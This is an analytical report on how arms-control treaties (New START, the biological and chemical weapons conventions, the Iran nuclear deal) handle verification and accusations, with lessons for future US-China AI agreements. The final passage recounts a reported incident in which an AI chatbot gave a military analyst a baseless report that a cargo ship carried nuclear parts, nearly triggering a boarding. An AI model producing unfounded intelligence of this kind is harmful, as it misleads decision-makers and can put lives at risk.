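There is still a case for the US countermeasures under New START. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said they were meant both to restore compliance and to deny Russia the benefits of a treaty it would not carry out. They achieved the second aim, and may have made it easier for Washington to stay within the limits without appearing to tolerate cheating. They also didn't start a spiral. Russia had retaliated against the Open Skies restrictions with new ones of its own, but it didn't change its position in response to the New START measures. It is uncertain how much credit the countermeasures deserve, because both governments had already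 said they would keep to the limits, and neither needed more warheads urgently enough to break that promise openly.

### Limits that nobody could fully check

Satellites could still do part of the inspectors' work, because silos, submarines and bombers are large and hard to hide, and both governments had years of data on them. But a missile that can carry several warheads looks the same from above with one as with four. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms control experts, expected each side to lose confidence over time in the other's warhead numbers. SALT II had survived without inspectors partly because it limited launchers, whereas New START's most important limit was on warheads, which only inspectors on site could count. AI developers will face a similar problem, because satellites can see data centres but not the models trained in them.

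Russia's last declaration made matters worse because it put the country's total at 1,549 warheads, one below the ceiling. A single missile returning from maintenance with four warheads would have raised the total to 1,553 unless another missile had left service. The treaty's notifications would have let American analysts follow such movements.

In its 2025 report, the State Department expressed "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale during 2024, but thought Russia might at times have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number. It called this a serious concern but did not claim a violation. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it was keeping to the limits, but declined to discuss American doubts or provide information that might ease them. The department admitted that even inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty.

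So the promise probably held in military terms. A few extra warheads would not have changed the balance between two countries with well over a thousand each, and the department found that Russia's noncompliance did not threaten American national security. Preparing to exceed the limits by hundreds would have taken more activity at more bases, which satellites had a better chance of noticing. But nobody could show that Russia had not exceeded them by a few warheads, and Russia was no better able to check American compliance. It had the published American totals for March 2023, but no inspectors to compare them with the missiles.

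### After the treaty

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The parties had used the only extension it allowed, so keeping its limits in place required either a new treaty or a political promise. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep observing them if the United States did the same. On the day the treaty expired, President Trump replied that the two countries should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending New START. On 11 February Russian officials said they would respect the limits for as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

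The offer resembled Reagan's pledge on SALT II, but each government now had much less evidence of the other's restraint than New START had provided. The United States never formally accepted the offer. Lewis and Stein, in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a replacement. When the six months ended, a source told Kommersant that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in proposing anything more (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In November Russia and its military allies publicly regretted that nobody had taken up the offer to preserve the limits (Sputnik, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026).

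Washington's reluctance has more to do with China than with Russian cheating. The Pentagon has estimated that China may have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, and some members of Congress want American forces ready for a future without the old limits. Trump wants China in any new treaty, but China has little reason to agree because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

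The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations. Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

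## The biological and chemical weapons treaties: accusations with and without inspectors

Russia turned away American inspectors under New START, but the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has never had inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Each treaty bans a whole class of weapons, and nearly every country has joined both, so comparing them helps show what inspectors add when one member accuses another.

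### Consultation and complaint

The Biological Weapons Convention bans its members from developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins, except in types and quantities that peaceful or protective purposes justify. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The anthrax is the same in both cases, so an accuser has to prove intention as well as possession.

Under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, members promise to consult one another about any problem in applying the treaty, and any of them can call for a formal meeting. Both sides can present their case there, but the meeting has no investigators. It reaches conclusions only by consensus, so the accuser and the accused can each block a finding they reject. Article VI lets a member complain to the UN Security Council, which may then investigate unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the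 investigation. Parties to the treaty promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) reports that Cuba requested a meeting in 1997, alleging that an American plane had released insect pests while crossing the island. The treaty's members reached no definite conclusion about the allegation, partly because the science was complicated and months had passed since the alleged release.

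### Visits that produced a counter-accusation

The Soviet Union committed the gravest known violation. After joining the treaty, it ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. Russia admitted this in 1992. That September it began the trilateral process with the United States and Britain, which wanted to confirm that the programme had ended. Russia announced that it had stopped offensive research, closed its testing facility and halved the staff of its military biological programmes, according to an American statement published by the Federation of American Scientists.

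The three governments agreed that American and British experts could visit civilian sites in Russia, and that Russian experts could then make comparable visits in the West. Reciprocal visits to military sites would follow. By April 1994 the Western experts had visited five non-military sites, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 12 April 1994 vol 241 c19W* (1994), a minister's answer to the British Parliament.

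Because the Soviet programme had hidden in civilian institutes, Russia could argue that Western drug companies deserved the same scrutiny, and it asked to see commercial sites. In early 1994 its experts visited several, including a Pfizer plant in Indiana that the US Army had built during the Second World War to make anthrax bombs. Russian officials afterwards cited the plant as evidence that the United States had kept a capacity for germ warfare. The plant's history made this charge easy, and so did the original agreement. Under its text, also published by FAS, the three governments were to look for equipment or "excess capacity" that did not fit a site's stated purpose, and many ordinary factories have spare capacity.

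The process then stalled over access to the military sites. David Franz, an American participant, told the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011) about haggling in Moscow in October 1994 over how many laboratories each side could visit, how many inspectors could come and what the hosts could cover up. The governments never agreed on the rules, and the talks had lapsed by about 1996 without Western experts ever getting into the main military laboratories.

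Franz thinks the Americans should have brought more scientists and worked with the Russians on a common problem, instead of trying to force Russian scientists to admit wrongdoing. That is close to the managerial school's advice, and it might have made the visits friendlier. It is less clear whether it would have opened the military laboratories, which mattered most.

Secrecy made the deadlock easier to sustain. Another minister's answer, Hansard's *HC Deb 20 April 1994 vol 241 c548W* (1994), said that the three governments could exchange information only in confidence, so Britain could not reveal what it had learned. Working in private had given governments in the ABM Treaty's commission room to correct themselves, but here it left other members of the convention unable to judge who was obstructing whom. The United States still accuses Russia of running an offensive programme.

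### The protocol the United States rejected

A wider attempt began at a special conference in September 1994, as Dando and Whitby (2025) recount in a memoir of the negotiations. Over the next seven years, members worked on a legally binding draft protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and plants, accept visits to some of them, and allow investigations of suspected violations.

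In 2001 the United States rejected the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in the SIPRI chapter *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, write that other governments knew Washington disliked the draft, but few expected it to abandon the negotiating format as well. They list three American objections: the protocol would verify little, it would let violators claim to be in compliance, and it would expose the secrets of biotechnology firms and national biodefence laboratories.

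The worry about trade secrets had some basis. A biotechnology company's most valuable property may be a strain of microbe or the recipe for growing it, and an inspector who takes a sample from a fermenter may carry the strain away. American drug companies had also learned from Pfizer's experience in 1994 that a visit could end in an accusation. The worry about biodefence is less convincing as a reason to have no visits at all. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small production plant to study the threat. The US government called the projects defensive, but other governments would have had good reason to want to see them.

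A ban on biological weapons is harder to verify than one on chemical weapons, because a chemical programme needs tonnes of material, while a country can destroy a stock of bacteria and regrow it from a vial within weeks. Suppose visits to biological sites exposed only 20 percent of violators and wrongly raised the alarm at 5 percent of innocent countries. An observer who puts the chance of a violation at 10 percent should lower it only to 8.6 percent after a clean visit, so the visit would reassure only people who misunderstood how little it showed. After an alarm, the observer should raise the estimate only to 31 percent, so most alarms would be false.

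But the draft also provided for investigations of specific charges, which can be far more informative than routine visits because the accuser says where to look. The United States rejected the entire draft, and so gave up a body that might have cleared it of a false charge.

### Russia's complaint about Ukraine

Two weeks after invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia alleged that the United States was paying for biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States did fund laboratories there, under a programme originally set up to secure dangerous materials left over from the Soviet Union, but said they worked on disease surveillance and public health. When the World Health Organization advised Ukraine to destroy dangerous pathogens so that shelling could not release them, Russia treated the destruction as a cover-up.

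By August, Russia had taken the matter to the Security Council three times. The Trench reports that each time, the UN's disarmament office said it had no indications to support the allegations. But the office had no mandate to investigate, so its answer could do little to settle the dispute.

Russia then called a consultative meeting under Article V, held in Geneva that September. Russia presented documents and questions, and the United States and Ukraine answered them. Most governments that took a position found the answers satisfactory, but Russia did not. The final report recorded only that the members had reached no consensus.

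In October Russia became the first country to file a complaint under Article VI. It proposed that a commission of all fifteen Security Council members investigate, which would have put both the accuser and the accused among the judges. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the proposal; the United States, Britain and France voted against it; and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favor, so this one would have failed even without a veto.

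The evidence strongly suggests that the charge was false, and the abstentions suggest that most Council members saw no good reason for an inquiry on Russia's terms. But no neutral expert inspected the laboratories on behalf of the convention, and Russia still repeats the accusation. Russia has also raised it in the negotiations on strengthening the treaty, where it wants members to report on military laboratories abroad.

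### How the chemical convention handles suspicion

Members of the chemical convention must declare any chemical weapons they have, the plants that made them, and commercial plants that handle chemicals of concern. OPCW inspectors visit the declared sites, check them against the declarations and watch the destruction of weapons. By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. Several writers on AI cite these inspections as a precedent, including Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

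Routine inspections do little to uncover sites that a government has hidden. A member that suspects one can start by asking the other government for clarification, either directly or through the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. The other government has ten days to answer. If the doubt remains 60 days after the request to the Council, the accuser can ask for a special session of all the members.

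A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member has no right under the treaty to refuse. The convention sets out a timetable:

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Within 12 hours of receiving the request | The Executive Council can stop the inspection, but only by a three-quarters majority |
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors land | The OPCW tells the host which site they will inspect |
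| Within 12 hours of landing | The host starts recording all vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 36 hours of landing | The host brings the inspectors to the edge of the site |
| Within 108 hours of landing | The host lets them in |
| Up to 84 hours after that | The inspectors work inside, for longer if the host agrees |
| Within 30 days of the end | The inspectors deliver their final report |

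A challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members vote to stop it. An Article VI investigation, by contrast, needs nine votes in the Security Council, and any permanent member can veto it.

Once inside, the inspectors work under rules called managed access, which let the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may put away documents, cover equipment and switch off computers. It may limit the analysis of a sample to whether it contains certain banned chemicals, so that a company needn't reveal what else is in its product. It can also limit the inspectors to some of the buildings, which they choose at random. Whenever it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way.

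Letting inspectors enter only a random selection of buildings protects a site's secrets, but the inspectors may miss a violation. If a site has 50 buildings and they may enter ten, they have a 20 percent chance of entering the one building that hides a weapon. If five buildings hold evidence, the chance of entering at least one of them rises to 69 percent. Managed access is therefore better at exposing a large programme than a small one.

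### Why no member has used it

In nearly 30 years, no country has requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States has for years publicly accused Iran and Russia of violating the convention. Defenders of the procedure say that it deters cheating simply by existing, and that members can usually settle their doubts through quiet clarification. Some doubts have probably been settled that way, but not the American doubts about Iran and Russia.

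A more likely explanation is that the accuser has too much to lose. It must name a site, which may reveal how it got its intelligence. The host can learn the location as many as five days before the inspectors get in, and might use that time to move a small stock of chemicals, although traces are harder to remove. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to have been cleared, and the Council can consider whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and should pay for it. The accused may also demand an inspection in return.

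Some governments would also rather not set a precedent for inspections of their own sites. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty has no such exception. The United States evidently did not trust managed access to protect all its secrets.

Habit may now discourage challenges as much as any of this. Because nobody has ever made one, doing so would look extraordinary, and governments choose milder tools. After the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia but asked the OPCW only to identify the nerve agent. A few routine challenges in the 1990s, at sites nobody seriously suspected, might have made the procedure easier to use.

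### Syria and the rejected findings

Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, after a sarin attack at Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The OPCW verified the destruction of the chemicals and all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. Members had less need to request a challenge inspection there, because a special decision that year already let inspectors visit other sites that a member named.

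The inspectors never accepted the declaration as complete. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) counts 26 issues that its staff have raised since 2014, and Syria has resolved seven of them. The attacks continued, and the UN and the OPCW set up a joint team to identify those responsible. In 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. Syria and its ally Russia denied this, and Russia ended the team's mandate with a Security Council veto.

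In June 2018 a large majority of members got around the veto by voting to have the OPCW itself identify those responsible. Its new team also found that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the investigators relied on evidence from areas held by Assad's opponents. The objection about evidence had some merit, since investigators had been unable to visit Khan Shaykhun safely. Two former inspectors also disputed the OPCW's account of a chlorine attack at Douma in 2018, and Russia emphasized their dissent.

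In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the places where it had prepared the sarin attacks. Syria declared neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended its right to vote, the first time they had punished a member in this way, according to Newsday (2026). L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the penalty largely symbolic. Syria stayed in the treaty and continued to deny the accusations.

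The dispute progressed only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government opened sites and handed over documents, and in May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (2026), Fadel Abdulghany, who heads a Syrian human rights group, adds that the inspectors recovered ingredients for sarin and a stabiliser that tied government forces to earlier attacks. The finds prove that the 2013 declaration was false and make the investigators' findings harder to dismiss, though they do not by themselves prove who carried out each attack.

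The members restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. Sputnik reported that Russia's delegation welcomed what it called agreement on closing the Syrian chemical file, although the Executive Council had said it would keep monitoring Syria. More than 100 undeclared locations may have played some part in the old programme. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he doubted the declaration would ever be completely accurate.

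A case in Syria shows how much an accused government's reputation affects the way other states interpret evidence. In January 2026 the OPCW learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. Syria's new government reported the loss and opened an investigation, and six months later the members restored its vote. Under Assad, most members would have assumed that the government had hidden the cylinders.

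The inspectorate gave every other government an account that came from neither side, although it did not make Syria comply or persuade Russia. That account was enough for a majority to penalize Syria and set conditions for lifting the penalty, and it left detailed questions for a more willing government to answer. The biological convention's members have no comparable account to work from, whether a charge is true, like the one against the Soviet Union, or false, like Russia's in 2022.

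### Why nobody leaves

SALT II and the INF Treaty ended after accusations of cheating. The biological and chemical weapons conventions have stayed in force, and no member has left either one over alleged cheating, but they fail in a different way because serious accusations go unanswered for years.

One reason is that a government that suspects its rival of making germ weapons seldom wants its own, because they are hard to control and it has other ways to deter an attack. Leaving the treaty would also make it look interested in having them. By contrast, Reagan gained bombers that his air force wanted when he stopped observing SALT II, and an AI company that drops a safeguard may gain customers.

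This kind of survival has value. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the biological convention much of the credit for germ weapons spreading less widely than many people feared. But the Soviet Union ran its programme for almost two decades while it was a member, so a long membership list is poor evidence of compliance.

### The talks in Geneva

In 2022, a few weeks after the vote on Russia's complaint, members of the biological convention agreed to discuss verification for the first time in 21 years. They set up a working group that must report to a review conference in 2027. The group's tenth and last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026 with a message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who reminded delegates that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced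 biological weapons* (2026).

By the end of August, the group's delegates had accepted 93.5 percent of the draft report, in formal or informal sessions. But the group works by consensus, so all of that text is provisional until they accept the whole report. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two countries that have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned the references to legally binding measures. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* identifies another obstacle, an old dispute over export controls on biological materials and technology, which has little to do with inspections but can still prevent agreement.

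Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal the process "risks imploding". Even a deal would not create an inspectorate, because the draft would leave verification to another working group. Delegates have not yet agreed whether that group may discuss binding rules.

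## The Iran nuclear deal: a dispute procedure with a deadline

Members of the biological and chemical weapons conventions can leave an accusation unanswered for years. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to prevent that. They limited each stage of a dispute to a few weeks, and after the last stage a single accuser could bring back United Nations sanctions without winning a vote. The procedure did not save the deal. The United States left without using it, Iran and the Europeans disagreed about whether Iran had used it, and the Europeans took more than five years to complete it.

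### The bargain

Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran limited its nuclear programme, and the UN, the European Union and the United States lifted their nuclear sanctions. The other participants were Britain, China, France, Germany and Russia. The main limits were on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that power stations and bombs use. For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent uranium-235, compared with about 90 percent for weapons-grade uranium. Over the same period it would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium (weighed as uranium hexafluoride) and enrich nothing at its Fordow site. For ten years it would run no more than 5,060 of its basic centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would keep inspectors in Iran and check the limits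 with electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously.

### Thirty-five days, then the Security Council

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) includes the full text of the deal as an annex. Paragraph 36 of the deal sets out what a participant could do if it thought another was breaking its commitments.

| Who considers the complaint | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The Joint Commission, on which all the participants sit | 15 days, or longer if all agree |
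| Foreign ministers, if any participant asks | 15 days, or longer if all agree |
| An advisory board, alongside the ministers or instead of them, if either side of the dispute asks | 15 days to give a non-binding opinion |
| The Joint Commission again, with the board's opinion | 5 days |
| The complainant, if it is still dissatisfied and considers the problem "significant non-performance" | None |

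Each side chose one member of the advisory board, and the third was independent. Without extensions, the process took at most 35 days. The complainant could then stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part", notify the Security Council, or both. The procedure combined the consultation that the managerial school of treaty scholars recommends with the punishment that that school's critics think necessary. But nobody could give a binding ruling, so the complainant decided for itself whether the violation was serious enough to act on.

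Normally an accuser has to win a vote in the Security Council, as Russia failed to do over the Ukrainian laboratories. Under Resolution 2231, once a participant notified the Council of alleged noncompliance, members had 30 days to vote on keeping the sanctions lifted. If nobody proposed a resolution to do so within ten days, the Council's president had to. Unless the Council adopted it, six earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force automatically, a mechanism diplomats called "snapback". Russia and China could not use a veto to protect Iran, because the sanctions returned without a vote. The United States, Britain or France could veto the resolution that would have kept the relief. The accuser could still stop the process within the 30 days by reporting that the parties had resolved the issue.

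Snapback was no use to Iran, because notifying the Council that another party was breaking the deal would have led to sanctions on Iran itself. Its only real remedy was to stop keeping its own commitments.

### A right to retaliate, as Iran read it

The United States promised in paragraph 26 not to reimpose the sanctions it had lifted. The same paragraph records that Iran "has stated" it would treat new sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments in whole or in part. Iran read paragraphs 26 and 36 together as giving it the right to reduce its compliance, and called the reductions "remedial measures".

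Paragraph 26 gives this reading limited support, since the other participants recorded Iran's position without saying they accepted it. Paragraph 36 is better evidence because it expressly lets a dissatisfied complainant stop performing its commitments. Neither paragraph requires proportionality or the other conditions that international law places on countermeasures, so a complainant that had gone through the procedure could exceed one limit by a kilogram or abandon every limit at once.

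### Why good findings did not keep the United States in

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal and would restore its sanctions. The next day the IAEA's director general confirmed that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments (Amano (2018), in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano Following President Trump's Announcement*).

In *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2018), Trump objected that the limits would expire, that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups, and that inspectors had no "unqualified right" to enter military sites. He did not name a limit that Iran had exceeded, and he said that Iran could end up close to a bomb "even if Iran fully complies". He also cited documents that Israel had taken from Iran as proof that Iran had lied about wanting only peaceful nuclear energy. *Iran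 Announces Countermoves on Nuclear Deal* (Arms Control Association, 2019) reports that Harvard researchers who studied some of the documents concluded that Iran had run an organised weapons programme until 2003 and had got further than the IAEA had reported. The documents are serious evidence of past deception, but they do not show that Iran broke the 2015 limits.

Some of these objections were fair. The cap on centrifuges lasted only ten years, and the right to inspect was qualified, although Amano had said earlier that his inspectors had been to every location they needed to visit. But paragraph 36 could not have resolved them, because it dealt with complaints that a participant was not keeping its commitments, and Trump wanted different commitments. Similarly, an outside assessor might prove that an AI company had kept its promise without persuading a rival that the promise was strict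 enough.

Still, the findings left the United States without a credible charge of cheating, which probably helped to keep the other participants in the deal. In August 2020, when Washington tried to trigger snapback itself, France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) refused to recognise the attempt. Their *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2020) called the American notification "incapable of having legal effect" because the United States had left the deal. Washington had an argument too, since Resolution 2231 names it as a participant, but UN sanctions did not return that year. The United States hardly needed them, because it could threaten foreign companies with its own sanctions for trading with Iran, despite its allies' support for the deal.

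### Five announced breaches

Iran did not retaliate for a year. By its own account, it complained under paragraph 36 on 10 May 2018, the Joint Commission met on 25 May, and the ministers met on 6 July. The remaining participants made eleven promises to protect Iran's trade. Iran's Foreign Ministry (2025) says that the Europeans either kept none of their promises or produced no practical result. The E3 say they kept all their commitments under the deal and set up INSTEX, a special channel for trade. Both accounts can be largely true, because the Europeans kept their own sanctions lifted but could not make banks and oil companies risk American penalties.

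In spring 2019 the United States stopped exempting countries that bought Iranian oil from sanctions. It also threatened sanctions on two arrangements that helped Iran stay within the deal: exporting surplus enriched uranium and storing heavy water, a material used in some reactors, in Oman. The Arms Control Association described this as an apparent effort to provoke Iran into a breach, but noted that Iran could have stayed under the caps in other ways, for instance by diluting uranium or slowing production.

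On 8 May 2019 Iran announced that it would stop observing the caps on both stocks. It gave the other participants 60 days to help with banking and oil sales, and threatened to drop further limits if they failed. In *SNSC in a Statement Addressing Nuclear Deal Parties* (2019), Iran's Supreme National Security Council promised to resume the suspended commitments "whenever our demands are met". Iran reduced its compliance in five steps over eight months. In the last, on 5 January 2020, it gave up the limit on the number of centrifuges, as Davenport (2020) describes in *Iran Abandons Uranium Limits*. The inspectors stayed, and Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, called all five steps reversible.

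The table shows how far Iran eventually went. The figures for 2019 to 2020 and 2025 come from a European letter to the Security Council (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward (2025), in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025*), which cites IAEA reports.

| | Limit | February 2019 | November 2019 to February 2020 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg | 81% of the cap | Over the cap | 28 times the cap or more |
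| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | Within the limit | 4.5% | 60% |
| Enrichment at Fordow | None | None | Resumed | Up to 60% |
| Heavy water | 130 tonnes | 124.8 tonnes | 132.7 tonnes | Unknown to inspectors |
| Monitoring under the deal | Full | Full | Continuing | Stopped |

At first the clause seems to have slowed the breakdown. Iran could reduce its compliance in steps instead of leaving the deal, and it used the time between steps to bargain. It announced each breach, gave its reasons and said what it wanted in return, so nobody had to guess whether it was cheating in secret. That removed the false alarms that destroy cooperation under tit-for-tat.

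The United States had broken the deal and left, so Iran put pressure on the Europeans instead, who could not deliver what it wanted. Iran then treated each missed deadline as a reason for another breach. American countermeasures under New START withheld only what Russia had already stopped providing, but Iran's timetable set no such limit. Zarif described the fifth step as the final one, yet Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent and ended the deal's extra monitoring.

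The steps were also less reversible than Zarif said. Iran could dilute uranium and put centrifuges back into storage, but its engineers would keep what they had learned from running advanced centrifuges. Inspectors could not fully reconstruct what had happened while they were not watching, and by May 2025 they had lost track of Iran's production and stock of centrifuges.

Iran might have left the deal altogether in 2018 without a clause that let it retaliate by suspending only some of its commitments, so the clause may have prolonged inspections by a year or two. It did not limit how far Iran went afterwards.

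### The European complaint

On 14 January 2020 the E3 referred Iran's breaches to the Joint Commission. Their *Joint statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2020) said that Iran had never triggered the dispute procedure and had no legal grounds to reduce its compliance. Zarif replied that Iran had used every stage of the procedure in 2018, and that the Europeans had not objected at the time. He argued that they could not bring a complaint against a lawful response to an earlier violation. Abbas Araghchi, who was foreign minister in 2025, called such a complaint "remedy against remedy".

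Iran has the better argument about whether it triggered the procedure. Paragraph 36 required only that Iran refer an issue to the Joint Commission, and the Commission met at Iran's request 15 days later. The E3 have since stressed that theirs was the first referral the deal's coordinator acknowledged, but paragraph 36 does not mention acknowledgement.

Iran's objection to the European complaint is weaker. Paragraph 36 does not exempt a party from complaints once it has started retaliating. If it did, whoever complained first could retaliate as much as it liked. Under the European position, though, Iran would have had to keep every limit while receiving little of the trade it had been promised. The advisory board could have given a non-binding opinion on this.

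The participants soon dropped the deadlines. Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief and the deal's coordinator, announced on 24 January that they agreed they needed more time (Borrell (2020), in *Statement by High Representative Josep Borrell following consultations with JCPOA participants*). On 4 February they extended the discussion indefinitely, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. This stage of the dispute procedure was meant to last 15 days, but the meetings continued for more than five years. Beutin and colleagues blame Iran for rejecting two proposed settlements in 2022.

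Every participant had a reason to wait. The procedure's final step was a penalty that would restore all the old UN sanctions at once, and Iran had warned that it would respond by leaving the deal. The Europeans had no smaller penalty to use in the Security Council, so they preferred to keep talking while they hoped for a settlement.

### Sanctions return

Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, regardless of what the Joint Commission did, and the right to trigger snapback would expire with it. Because snapback took 30 days, the Europeans had to trigger it by 18 September.

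Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The E3 offered to extend the resolution if Iran took specific steps to address their most immediate concerns. Araghchi refused on 27 August, insisting that the resolution expire on time, and the next day the E3 notified the Council. China and Russia proposed a six-month extension instead, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). The Council did not adopt a resolution to preserve the sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned in late September.

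The facts strongly supported the European case. By May 2025 Iran held 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, more than nine times the amount that the IAEA considers potentially enough for a bomb. No other country without nuclear weapons was producing such material. Iran argued that it had exceeded the limits only after the United States broke the deal. The US breach explains why Iran began exceeding them, but it does not show that the uranium had a civilian use.

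The threat of snapback, a penalty designed to be automatic, was in place throughout but did not deter these breaches. American sanctions had already taken away much of what Iran stood to lose, and years of extensions suggested that the Europeans were reluctant to act. The threat may still have deterred Iran from leaving the deal outright, because in August 2025 it was still defending its conduct as a participant.

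By using the penalty, the Europeans also lost their best bargaining tool. During the 30 days, they could have withdrawn the notification in return for inspections. The sanctions returned by default, which kept Russia and China from blocking them, but lifting them now requires a new Council resolution that the United States or any other permanent member can veto.

An automatic legal effect could not make every government enforce the sanctions either. Russia and China rejected the European notification, and a year later the UN sanctions committee was paralysed, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026).

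A new war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026. A preliminary agreement in June to end it left the nuclear questions for later talks. The same month, the IAEA's board found Iran in noncompliance with its separate obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 9 September, the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such report in 20 years. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto new measures.

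Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors after the bombing in June 2025, two months before the European notification, so snapback did not cause the loss of inspections. But the sanctions have not restored access either. Iran says that military attacks have made safe visits to the damaged sites "materially impossible", and its president has offered verification only as part of a wider agreement. On 19 November 2026 the United States and the E3 were still asking Iran to let inspectors in, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

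## Verification and dispute procedures proposed for AI agreements

The Iran deal set limits that inspectors could measure and a timetable for complaints. The United States and China have nothing comparable for AI. They have begun a dialogue and promised to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has accepted a limit that the other could accuse it of breaking. Researchers have studied how governments might check compliance with such limits, and a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted a full treaty that includes a dispute procedure (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

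### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

According to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) on 8 September 2026. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had already defended distillation in July as a standard technique. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) adds that China responded to the September accusation and still took part in AI talks that month.

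Distillation is common, and although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, no agreement between the two governments forbids it. The charge therefore did not concern a broken commitment, and China had no promise of its own to drop in return.

Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the US and China had held their first AI dialogue by 24 September. At the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They did not agree on any limits. The US trade representative had said that export controls on chips were not on the agenda.

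A near-disaster that spring suggests a use for such a channel. According to a CNN report of 18 September, retold by Huxiu, a US military intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and realised it was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government mentioned the episode when it announced the channel.

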